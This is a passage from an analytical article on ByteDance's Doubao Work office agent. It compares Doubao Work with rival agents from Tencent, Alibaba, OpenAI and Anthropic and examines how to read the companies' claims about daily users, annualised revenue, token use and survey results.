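The savings at Hisun are easier to credit to the agent, because moving the labels into Feishu wouldn't find a wrong word or an ingredient that breaks the rules. Huang's decision to separate reading the text from judging it was also essential. Another company could give the same software whole pages, get back corrected text, and miss the errors on the box.

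## How commentators judged it against rival office agents

Most commentators treated Doubao Work as ByteDance's entry into a competition that Tencent and Alibaba had already begun. Caixin described the companies as competing to be the "gateway" for office work, the place where employees start a task. Commentators largely agreed on what the agent does, but disagreed more about whether Feishu gives it a lasting advantage.

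### The rival products

Tencent's WorkBuddy is the most direct competitor. According to CnTechPost's *Tencent debuts WorkBuddy as easy-to-use version of OpenClaw* (2026), it started as a desktop program that could use all of OpenClaw's skills. Since 14 October it has also worked inside WeCom (企业微信), Tencent's workplace messaging app. 凤凰网科技 reported that Alibaba built QwenWork (千问办公, also translated as Qianwen Office) by merging QoderWork, MuleRun and Wukong. Kingsoft Office offers WPS Lingxi alongside its WPS document software.

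| Agent | Maker | Release | Workplace platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPS Lingxi | Kingsoft Office | 2025 | WPS 365 |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic | January 2026 | none of its own |
| WorkBuddy | Tencent | 9 March 2026 | WeCom |
| Claude Tag | Anthropic | 23 June 2026 (beta) | Slack, owned by Salesforce |
| ChatGPT Work | OpenAI | 9 July 2026 | none of its own |
| QwenWork | Alibaba | 3 August 2026 (public beta) | DingTalk |
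| Doubao Work | ByteDance | 25 August 2026 | Feishu |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so most of ByteDance's customers can't easily choose their products instead. Those products are still useful for judging how new ByteDance's ideas were.

### Similar functions, different defaults

The listed functions of these agents differ little. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced ChatGPT Work about seven weeks before ByteDance launched Doubao Work. ChatGPT Work splits a goal into steps, makes spreadsheets, slides, documents and web apps, operates a browser and desktop programs, and takes instructions from a phone. ByteDance lists almost the same functions for Doubao Work.

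The choice of models doesn't set Doubao Work apart either. 龙 reported that by August WorkBuddy offered models from at least five families, and Alibaba and Baidu both added outside models to their agents on 14 August.

Shared agents have also become common. Among the products in the table, Claude Tag came first, and ByteDance's shared agent followed in September. QwenWork 2.0 added a "digital employee" called 小Q on 9 November. According to a TMTPost column, Google announced in the autumn that companies could give an AI its own account and let staff assign it work in a chat.

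But agents with the same functions can behave differently. In September's sales test, for example, Doubao Work and QwenWork calculated very different totals from the same records.

Their rules for sharing information differ too. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), administrators decide which channels share a memory, so an agent set up for sales won't pass what it remembers to one set up for engineering. ByteDance's AI coworker can carry information between groups unless a team takes steps to prevent it. Claude Tag's log also records who requested each task, which the published descriptions of ByteDance's logs don't mention. For a company with confidential projects, these differences could matter more than whether an agent can make videos.

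### How late ByteDance was

Jiang Han, a senior researcher at the Chinese think tank Pangoal Institution, called the launch a "defensive attack" in an interview with Securities Times. WorkBuddy was already in the lead and Alibaba had entered the market strongly. Jiang argued that ByteDance would lose influence over the gateway to office work if it didn't quickly offer a single brand. Combining Trae and Coze with Doubao would also stop several teams from splitting the company's computing power and data.

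Tencent released WorkBuddy five and a half months before ByteDance introduced the Doubao Work brand, but ByteDance already had similar products. Feishu relaunched Aily only ten days after WorkBuddy's release. In June, the Chinese edition of Trae's code editor was among the most visited desktop office agents, according to the research firm Analysys. ByteDance's problem was that its users and developers were spread over several products.

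ByteDance entered the market late but learned unevenly from what its competitors had tried. Doubao Work launched with only ByteDance's models and took two months to add models from other companies, although its competitors and ByteDance's own Trae Work already offered them when it launched.

ByteDance was late with a unified office agent, but Doubao Work could use Feishu's records from its first day, seven weeks before Tencent announced the full connection between WorkBuddy and WeCom. ByteDance was also early, at least among the large Chinese companies, with a shared agent that joins a team. It released this agent 12 weeks after Claude Tag but almost eight weeks before QwenWork 2.0.

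Jiang also warned ByteDance against being "heavy on tools, light on service". Office software has to fit complicated procedures, and a stronger model alone doesn't ensure that. The July reorganisation makes the warning more pressing, because the people who develop the product and those who help customers use it now belong to different parts of ByteDance. If the agent mishandles a factory's approval process, the service team has to report the problem to the developers.

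### Whether others can copy Feishu's context

Jiemian makes the strongest case for Feishu. It argues that a company can buy a model and build an agent quickly, but that another system can't soon reproduce the knowledge, working relationships and procedures the company has built up over years.

Jiemian also argues that, of the three main Chinese platforms, DingTalk began with a focus on management, WeCom on relationships and Feishu on the work itself. Feishu's documents, knowledge bases and tables may therefore contain more of what an agent needs. Feishu is popular with some companies that have complicated projects. Seven in ten of China's 30 best-selling new-energy car brands use it, though Jiemian acknowledges that this isn't a measure of market share.

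Goldman Sachs reached a related conclusion after visiting AI companies in Silicon Valley. In 龙's account, the bank expects value to move from the models towards proprietary data, business context and specialist knowledge. This supports the idea that context is valuable, but it isn't a reason to prefer Feishu over other platforms that hold such context.

The first objection is that competitors have large platforms of their own. WeCom has more than 14 million companies and organisations, according to IT168's *腾讯AI办公再进一步，企业微信与WorkBuddy 深度联合* (2026). With a company's authorisation, WorkBuddy can use ten kinds of WeCom functions, including messages, documents, meetings and file storage. According to 财新网's *腾讯AI办公智能体WorkBuddy打通企业微信* (2026), such links between an agent and its maker's messaging app are a main feature of the contest.

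Employees also use WeCom to talk to customers on WeChat, where it reaches 750 million users a day. Feishu largely lacks such a channel. 凤凰网科技 argues that this channel lets Tencent's agent reach beyond a company's internal work to the point of sale. A customer's complaint about a late order may be more useful to a retailer than another internal report, while a carmaker developing a new model may care more about its engineers' documents.

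A trial by 爱范儿 suggests that an agent can benefit from context on either platform. *企业微信和 WorkBuddy 组了个王炸局，AI 终于不用人伺候了* (2026) reports that AI used to save the editors 20 minutes on a monthly report, but collecting the material for it could take 15. They could now assign the job to WorkBuddy in WeCom with one sentence. If the connection removed all the collecting, the net saving would rise from five minutes to 20.

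WorkBuddy's connection to WeCom had gaps on its first day, however. 智东西 found that WorkBuddy could sort messages, process documents and return the results to WeCom, but its handling of approvals was still limited. Data from a user's existing WorkBuddy account also didn't carry over to the WeCom account. Copying Feishu's level of integration takes work even for a company that owns both the agent and the platform.

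The second objection is harder to answer, because a competitor doesn't have to copy Feishu's records if it can read them. IT168 reported that Alibaba's QwenWork already supported Feishu and DingTalk when it added WeCom on 18 August, a week before Doubao Work's release. A company can therefore keep its work in Feishu and use Alibaba's agent. Jiemian's own article describes Feishu opening its data and tools to outside agents.

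The advantage therefore belongs more to Feishu than to Doubao Work. A company with years of records in Feishu has a good reason to stay there, whichever agent it uses. Doubao Work benefits from a simple login and closer integration. ByteDance could increase that benefit by reserving some Feishu functions for its own agent, but this would make Feishu less attractive to customers who want a choice of agents.

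Some companies may also refuse to give any agent their most useful records. A December TMTPost column points to manufacturers, banks, hospitals and retailers, which often have complicated systems and strict limits on access. It argues that ByteDance's combination of a model and a workplace platform is promising, but that the company hasn't won yet.

### Choosing the agent that fits the platform

If the agents have similar functions and each works best with its maker's platform, it makes sense for a company to start with the agent made for the platform it already uses. Tencent makes this case for WorkBuddy, promising that companies won't have to change platforms, move data or learn new habits.

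In *千问办公2.0实测*, DoNews tested 小Q with old planning documents for a tea and coffee industry seminar. The reporters first needed a company account and had to put the documents and background information into DingTalk. A team that normally works in WeChat groups would have to move its material there before it could start.

Once the documents were available, 小Q did well. It sorted the tasks, noticed that the meal-voucher count didn't match the lunch-voucher markings, and found possible duplicate names on the lists. When a colleague wrote that 100 drinks might arrive half an hour late, it created a task to confirm the time instead of changing the schedule. But when another colleague took over and asked for the latest group messages, the connection returned an error, even though the agent's maker owns the platform.

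The rule is also less helpful for a company that uses several platforms. If a chain of shops talks to customers in WeCom and plans its products in Feishu, its agent for customer complaints should fit WeCom and its agent for product planning should fit Feishu. An outside agent that connects to both platforms might be better than either if the two jobs regularly overlap.

An agent's integration with its platform doesn't make up for poor results. If an outside agent takes 20 minutes longer to prepare for a task but saves an hour of corrections, it is the better choice for that task.

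### Why the companies want office customers

The usual commercial explanation is that consumer AI has cost a lot and earned little. Lv cites promotions around the Lunar New Year, when Tencent announced a 1 billion yuan cash giveaway for its assistant Yuanbao and Alibaba announced a 3 billion yuan campaign for Qwen. Companies have clearer needs than people trying a chatbot, and they may pay for software that meets those needs.

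Five new AI products reduced Tencent's adjusted operating profit for the first quarter by 8.8 billion yuan, from 84.4 billion to 75.6 billion. The five include WorkBuddy and the coding tool CodeBuddy, so the reduction doesn't reflect the cost of consumer AI alone. Office agents also use a lot of computing power, so shifting from consumer AI to office products only helps if customers pay enough to cover it.

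Zhang Fa'en, AInnovation's chief scientist, doubts that selling agents to Chinese companies will be easy. American companies are used to paying for online software, and agents can take over the work of operating it. Chinese companies haven't fully developed that habit, so a supplier may have to persuade them to pay for software before it can sell them an agent. eWeek, drawing on Bloomberg's coverage, also considers adoption by companies Doubao's biggest test. The revenue that Tencent and ByteDance announced in November suggests that at least some customers are willing to pay.

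ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, gave a different reason at the September conference. He said the company would put more resources into the enterprise market because agents were becoming practical to use, according to Yicai's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*. This is compatible with the financial explanation, since a company has more reason to look for paying customers once it has a product they can use.

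The suppliers may want more than revenue. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said WorkBuddy was meant to spread a strategically important application and create a feedback loop, with revenue as a welcome effect. Baidu vice-president Wang Ying said new human knowledge and experience would matter more as models finished learning from public data. Jiang similarly expects success to depend on whether frequent office use helps ByteDance improve its models.

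This creates a conflict with customers, because the records from which a supplier could learn the most about office work are often the ones a company most wants to protect. Without training on the documents themselves, ByteDance could still learn something from whether users accept or reject a result, but a customer would need the contract to specify which of the two ByteDance may do.

### From individual time savings to company-wide gains

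Several commentators doubt that faster employees will make a whole company faster. Jiemian cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which only 21% of companies had fundamentally redesigned some of their workflows. The figure supports the idea that most companies had added AI to their old procedures. It doesn't show how much the other companies gained, and it predates Doubao Work.

If an agent cuts the time needed to write a proposal from three hours to 30 minutes, but the proposal then waits two days for a manager's approval, the customer hardly notices the difference. The company benefits only if the writer uses the saved time for something valuable or the customer gets an answer sooner. If everyone writes more proposals, the manager's queue may even grow.

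Alibaba similarly says in a blog post cited by DoNews that a report may be ready sooner, but the project can still stall while people add information, wait for a colleague's confirmation or hand over the work. Suppliers offer shared agents to solve this problem. These agents can track what is missing and remind the right person, which an individual's writing assistant usually doesn't do.

That answer is plausible for delays caused by forgotten messages, but less so when a manager has too many decisions to make. In the seminar test, 小Q was right to let people confirm the delivery time and who would receive the drinks, though the team still had to make both decisions. An agent that made them itself would save more time, but the team would have to accept the consequences of its mistakes.

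## What the usage, revenue and survey figures show

ByteDance announced on 18 November 2026 that Doubao Work had passed 8 million daily active users and 2 billion yuan of ARR from enterprise customers, less than three months after its release. It published the figures on a poster, 凤凰网科技 reported. Earlier that evening, Tencent had reported more than 10 million daily users for WorkBuddy in its results announcement.

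The two companies' figures are the best public evidence of how many people use these agents and how much customers pay for them. But neither company explained exactly what it counted, and the outside counts differ widely from theirs.

### Who counts as a daily user

ByteDance hasn't said who counts as a Doubao Work user, or whether use inside the Doubao desktop app and Feishu counts. An employee who opens it once in Feishu and closes it may count the same as one who spends an afternoon writing a report with it. The figure could also be an average over several weeks or the total for a single busy day.

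The definition matters because ByteDance's other products are so large. If one in 18 of Doubao's 145 million daily users at its February peak opened the work functions, Doubao Work would reach 8 million users without any from Feishu. TMTPost's *800万对1000万，腾讯字节又在AI办公杠上了* reports that ByteDance directs people to the product through a prominent "work" button in the Doubao desktop program and through videos demonstrating office tasks on Douyin, its Chinese short-video app. Many users who arrive this way may only be trying the product out of curiosity.

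The number of users on free subscriptions isn't public either. The launch offer of 30 free days can't explain the whole figure, because it had run out for the first users by late September. But people could still use the agent within a free allowance, and in mid-November ByteDance wasn't charging for small tasks.

### What outside firms counted

The table lists the companies' figures alongside counts published by two research firms, Analysys and QuestMobile. *China's desktop AI* (Zhu, 2026) reported the June count, and TMTPost reported the later ones. TMTPost treats QuestMobile's figures as September data.

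| Month | Source and measure | WorkBuddy | Doubao Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Analysys, desktop visits | 20.97 million | not yet released |
| September | Analysys, desktop visits | 85.34 million | 30.39 million |
| September | QuestMobile, monthly users | 32.35 million on three platforms | 2.05 million on PCs only |
| November | Companies, daily users | over 10 million | over 8 million |

Doubao Work had 30.39 million desktop visits in September, or about 1 million a day. One person can visit several times, so it probably averaged fewer than 1 million daily desktop users. Reaching 8 million daily users by mid-November would have required roughly eightfold growth in two months or a lot of use not counted in desktop visits, such as use inside Feishu. Growth and uncounted use probably both contributed. WorkBuddy's gap is smaller, with about 2.8 million desktop visits a day in September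 and 10 million daily users in November.

ByteDance's figure of 8 million users in a single day is higher than QuestMobile's September count of monthly users for Doubao Work's PC program, so it must include use outside that program, growth since September, or both. QuestMobile counted WorkBuddy's users on three platforms but Doubao Work's only on PCs, so its figures don't show that WorkBuddy had 16 times as many users.

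TMTPost considers the September data a poor guide because ByteDance was in the middle of a push for users. That is a good reason not to use the data to rank the two products in November. They still suggest that at least about 2 million people used Doubao Work on a PC in its first full month. ByteDance's larger figure has no outside support yet.

*千问办公多端月活第一背后* (数智前线, 2026) cites a newer QuestMobile report that puts the whole market at 193 million monthly users in October. The article names Alibaba's QwenWork as the leader across devices. Six weeks earlier, *3大巨头、19款应用，争抢AI时代的第一张船票* (李, 2026) reported that QuestMobile ranked Tencent first among office agents. Alibaba may have overtaken Tencent in that time, or the two rankings may cover different devices.

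The October total of 193 million is hard to take as a count of office workers. *互联网巨头抢滩AI办公* (2026), an article in the newspaper 经济参考报 (Economic Information Daily), puts the number of white-collar workers in China at about 120 million, and monthly users of desktop office agents at only about 30 million in late August. The October total may therefore include students and people who opened an agent once on a phone, or count the same person once for each product they use.

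### What the 2 billion yuan may contain

ARR is a yearly rate, so it can be much higher than the money received so far. If Doubao Work's ARR rose steadily from zero on 25 August to 2 billion yuan by 18 November, ByteDance would have earned only about 230 million yuan from it in those 12 weeks. The rest would depend on customers continuing to pay.

At the team plan's October price of 198 yuan per seat a month, or 2,376 yuan a year, the claimed 2 billion yuan would equal about 842,000 paid seats, a remarkable number of new seats to sell in 12 weeks. The real number is probably different, because large customers may get discounts and companies also buy AI points.

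Feishu's ARR was above 3 billion yuan in 2025, according to Yicai's *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据，AI办公进入实战期* (2026). Feishu took about six years from its public release to reach that level, while Doubao Work apparently reached two thirds of it in three months. Yicai attributes Doubao Work's speed partly to Feishu's existing customers.

Some of those customers were already paying for AI. Jiemian reported in September that more than 90% of Feishu's new customers had also bought its AI products, and that Feishu's ARR had grown 2.5 times as fast in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. According to Feishu billing documents cited by TMTPost, Aily was renamed Doubao Work Partner on 14 August, before the launch. Doubao's enterprise edition also became Doubao Work. ByteDance may therefore be counting contracts it first sold under the older names.

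Suppose a company pays Feishu 1 million yuan a year, including 300,000 for Aily. If ByteDance counts that 300,000 under Doubao Work when it renames Aily, Doubao Work's ARR rises by 300,000 yuan even though the company pays nothing extra. If another company adds Doubao Work to its Feishu contract for an extra 300,000 yuan a year, ARR rises by the same amount, but the revenue is new to ByteDance. The published total doesn't separate the two cases. ByteDance could separate them by publishing Feishu's ARR with and without Doubao Work, before and after the launch.

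It is also unclear how much of the ARR is strictly recurring. If ByteDance annualized one month's consumption, as it did for its AI model business in July, the figure includes usage that customers can cut at any time.

Doubao Work may earn more than the 2 billion yuan suggests, because the figure leaves out individual subscribers. They still pay Doubao's June prices, according to TMTPost. ByteDance hasn't published how many there are.

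### Why Tencent's figure isn't comparable

Tencent's Martin Lau said on the company's earnings call that WorkBuddy's annualized revenue, based on the previous seven days, was more than 500 million US dollars. Guangzhou Daily's *WorkBuddy为何能跑出十倍增长曲线？* (2026) reports that this is twice the revenue of Tencent Meeting, a seven-year-old video conferencing service.

Dividing 500 million dollars by 52 gives about 9.6 million dollars for the week. Yicai converts this to 64.55 million yuan, a rate of about 6.71 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, the two companies' figures are:

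| | In yuan | In US dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Work | 2 billion | 298 million | enterprise customers |
| WorkBuddy | 3.36 billion | 500 million | all revenue from one week, times 52 |

WorkBuddy's figure is 68% higher, but this is not a reliable measure of the relative size of Tencent's business. Yicai notes that a month is normally the shortest reasonable period to annualise, and that a quarter is more stable.

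Lau said that some users spend as much as 40,000 yuan a month on tokens, or 480,000 yuan a year. If such a user buys a month's supply during the measured week, and Tencent records it all as that week's revenue, multiplying by 52 to estimate annual revenue gives 2.08 million yuan. With many customers, such errors largely cancel out, because others will have bought their supply the week before.

A week that is unusual for everyone is a bigger problem. Tencent released its Hy4 model in early November. On LobsterAI, an office agent from the Chinese company NetEase Youdao, nearly half of users try a new model within three days of its release, according to 凤凰网's *中国办公Agent用户报告* (2026). If WorkBuddy's customers behave similarly, the weeks after Hy4's release may have brought in more than usual.

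The estimate could also be too low. WorkBuddy's third-quarter revenue was more than five times its second-quarter revenue, so if it keeps growing, it will exceed $500 million over the next 12 months. An annual contract, by contrast, adds the same amount to ARR however much the customer uses the agent that week.

财新网's *腾讯WorkBuddy和豆包办公日活破千万和800万 办公智能体竞争加剧* (2026) says that Tencent has more users but Doubao Work is better at making money. The totals don't support the claim about making money, since WorkBuddy's annualised revenue is about 336 yuan per daily user, compared with 250 yuan for Doubao Work. Doubao Work may still earn more from companies, because its revenue figure excludes individuals, but this can't be checked unless Tencent publishes its enterprise revenue separately.

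### What 100 trillion tokens a day measures

WorkBuddy's users consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day, which Tencent believes makes WorkBuddy China's largest AI application by token use. That averages about 10 million tokens for each of its 10 million users, far more text than anyone could read in a day. Agents use so many tokens because they may reprocess the same instructions, files and earlier results at each step of a task.

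The average also covers large differences between users. On LobsterAI, the top 5% of users consumed 53.5% of the computing power and the top 20% consumed 87.4%. If WorkBuddy's tokens were distributed the same way, its 500,000 heaviest users would average 107 million tokens a day and its 8 million lightest about 1.6 million. WorkBuddy's usage may be less concentrated, because LobsterAI is a smaller product and programming makes up 38.5% of its tasks.

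Token counts measure computing cost better than they measure useful work. An agent that writes a good report on the first attempt uses fewer tokens than one that fails twice and starts again. ByteDance hasn't published a token count for Doubao Work, which makes it harder to compare the two products' costs, but not their results.

### The Analysys and iMedia findings

Analysys surveyed 1,200 users of office agents and found that 55% had used WorkBuddy in the previous three months. Yicai reports that QwenWork and Doubao Work came "close behind" but doesn't give their percentages. It also doesn't say when Analysys ran the survey or how it found the participants.

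With a random sample of 1,200 people, the margin of error on the 55% would be about three percentage points. The choice of participants could matter much more. For instance, Analysys would probably find more WorkBuddy users if it recruited through WeChat than through Feishu. Doubao Work would also be at a disadvantage if the three months began before its release on 25 August.

The survey covers only people who already use office agents, so WorkBuddy's 55% is a share of that group, not of all Chinese office workers. Someone who tries all three products in a month counts as a user of each, so products with similar shares could still differ greatly in how much people use them.

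Analysys also asked how often people used their main agent. Among those who mainly used WorkBuddy, 92% used it frequently, compared with 88% for QwenWork. The difference could easily be chance if the groups were small, and high figures are unsurprising because people tend to use their main product often. Yicai gives no figure for Doubao Work, though one would have been the closest thing to an outside measure of its users' habits.

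According to a 2026 white paper by the research firm iMedia, as reported by Yicai, individuals still account for most use of office agents, though more companies are deploying them. About half of enterprise payment combines a basic subscription with charges for extra usage, but Yicai's wording leaves unclear whether this means half of the companies or half of the money. In its own summary, iMedia says only that payment models will become more varied.

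Doubao Work sells companies both subscriptions and extra usage, which makes its ARR harder to interpret. If a customer pays 100,000 yuan a year for subscriptions and 20,000 yuan for extra usage in one busy month, the supplier could report ARR of 100,000 yuan, or 340,000 yuan if it multiplies the extra 20,000 by 12 and adds it. Doubao Work's 2 billion yuan figure could therefore depend heavily on which method ByteDance chose.

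### Paying, staying and finishing work

Even with these uncertainties, the revenue figures are good evidence that companies will pay for office agents. The amount of new business would be small only if ByteDance were counting a great deal of old Feishu revenue. But a company that pays for Doubao Work as part of a Feishu contract may not have decided that the agent alone is worth its price.

Renewals will be a stronger test, but a customer that bought its first annual contract after the launch won't have to renew until late August 2027 at the earliest. Monthly customers could already have left, but ByteDance hasn't published how many did. Duan Bing, an analyst at the bank Nomura, told 经济参考报 in August that office agents were too similar and too easy to switch between, and that this discouraged users from paying. According to the article, companies are likely to be more loyal than individuals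 because changing systems costs them more.

Daily user counts don't measure retention either. A product can have 8 million DAU if 8 million people use it every working day, or if 80 million people each use it one day in ten. The second product has reached more people, but few of them rely on it. ByteDance could clarify this by publishing the share of September's new users who were still active in November, with separate figures for paying and non-paying users.

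A company can also be a customer without using an agent for much. Tencent says that 60% of China's top 100 companies have become WorkBuddy customers since it released an enterprise version in June. In a 2026 survey by the research firm IDC, cited by TMTPost, only 18% of Chinese companies had made agents part of their core business processes. The two figures cover different groups of companies, but both could be true even of large companies, because a single department may be enough to make a company a customer.

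Revenue also doesn't show that the business is profitable. Tencent's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter was 68.1 billion yuan, 15.2 billion less than it would have been without its new AI products. WorkBuddy accounts for only part of that difference, but at November's rate it would bring in only about 840 million yuan a quarter. ByteDance publishes no comparable accounts for Doubao Work. If Doubao Work's costs are similarly high, ByteDance may have to raise prices or limit usage even if customers are satisfied.

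None of these figures measures how much work the agents finish. An employee who gets a usable spreadsheet in ten minutes and one who gives up after an hour each count as one daily user, and the second may use more tokens and bring in more revenue.
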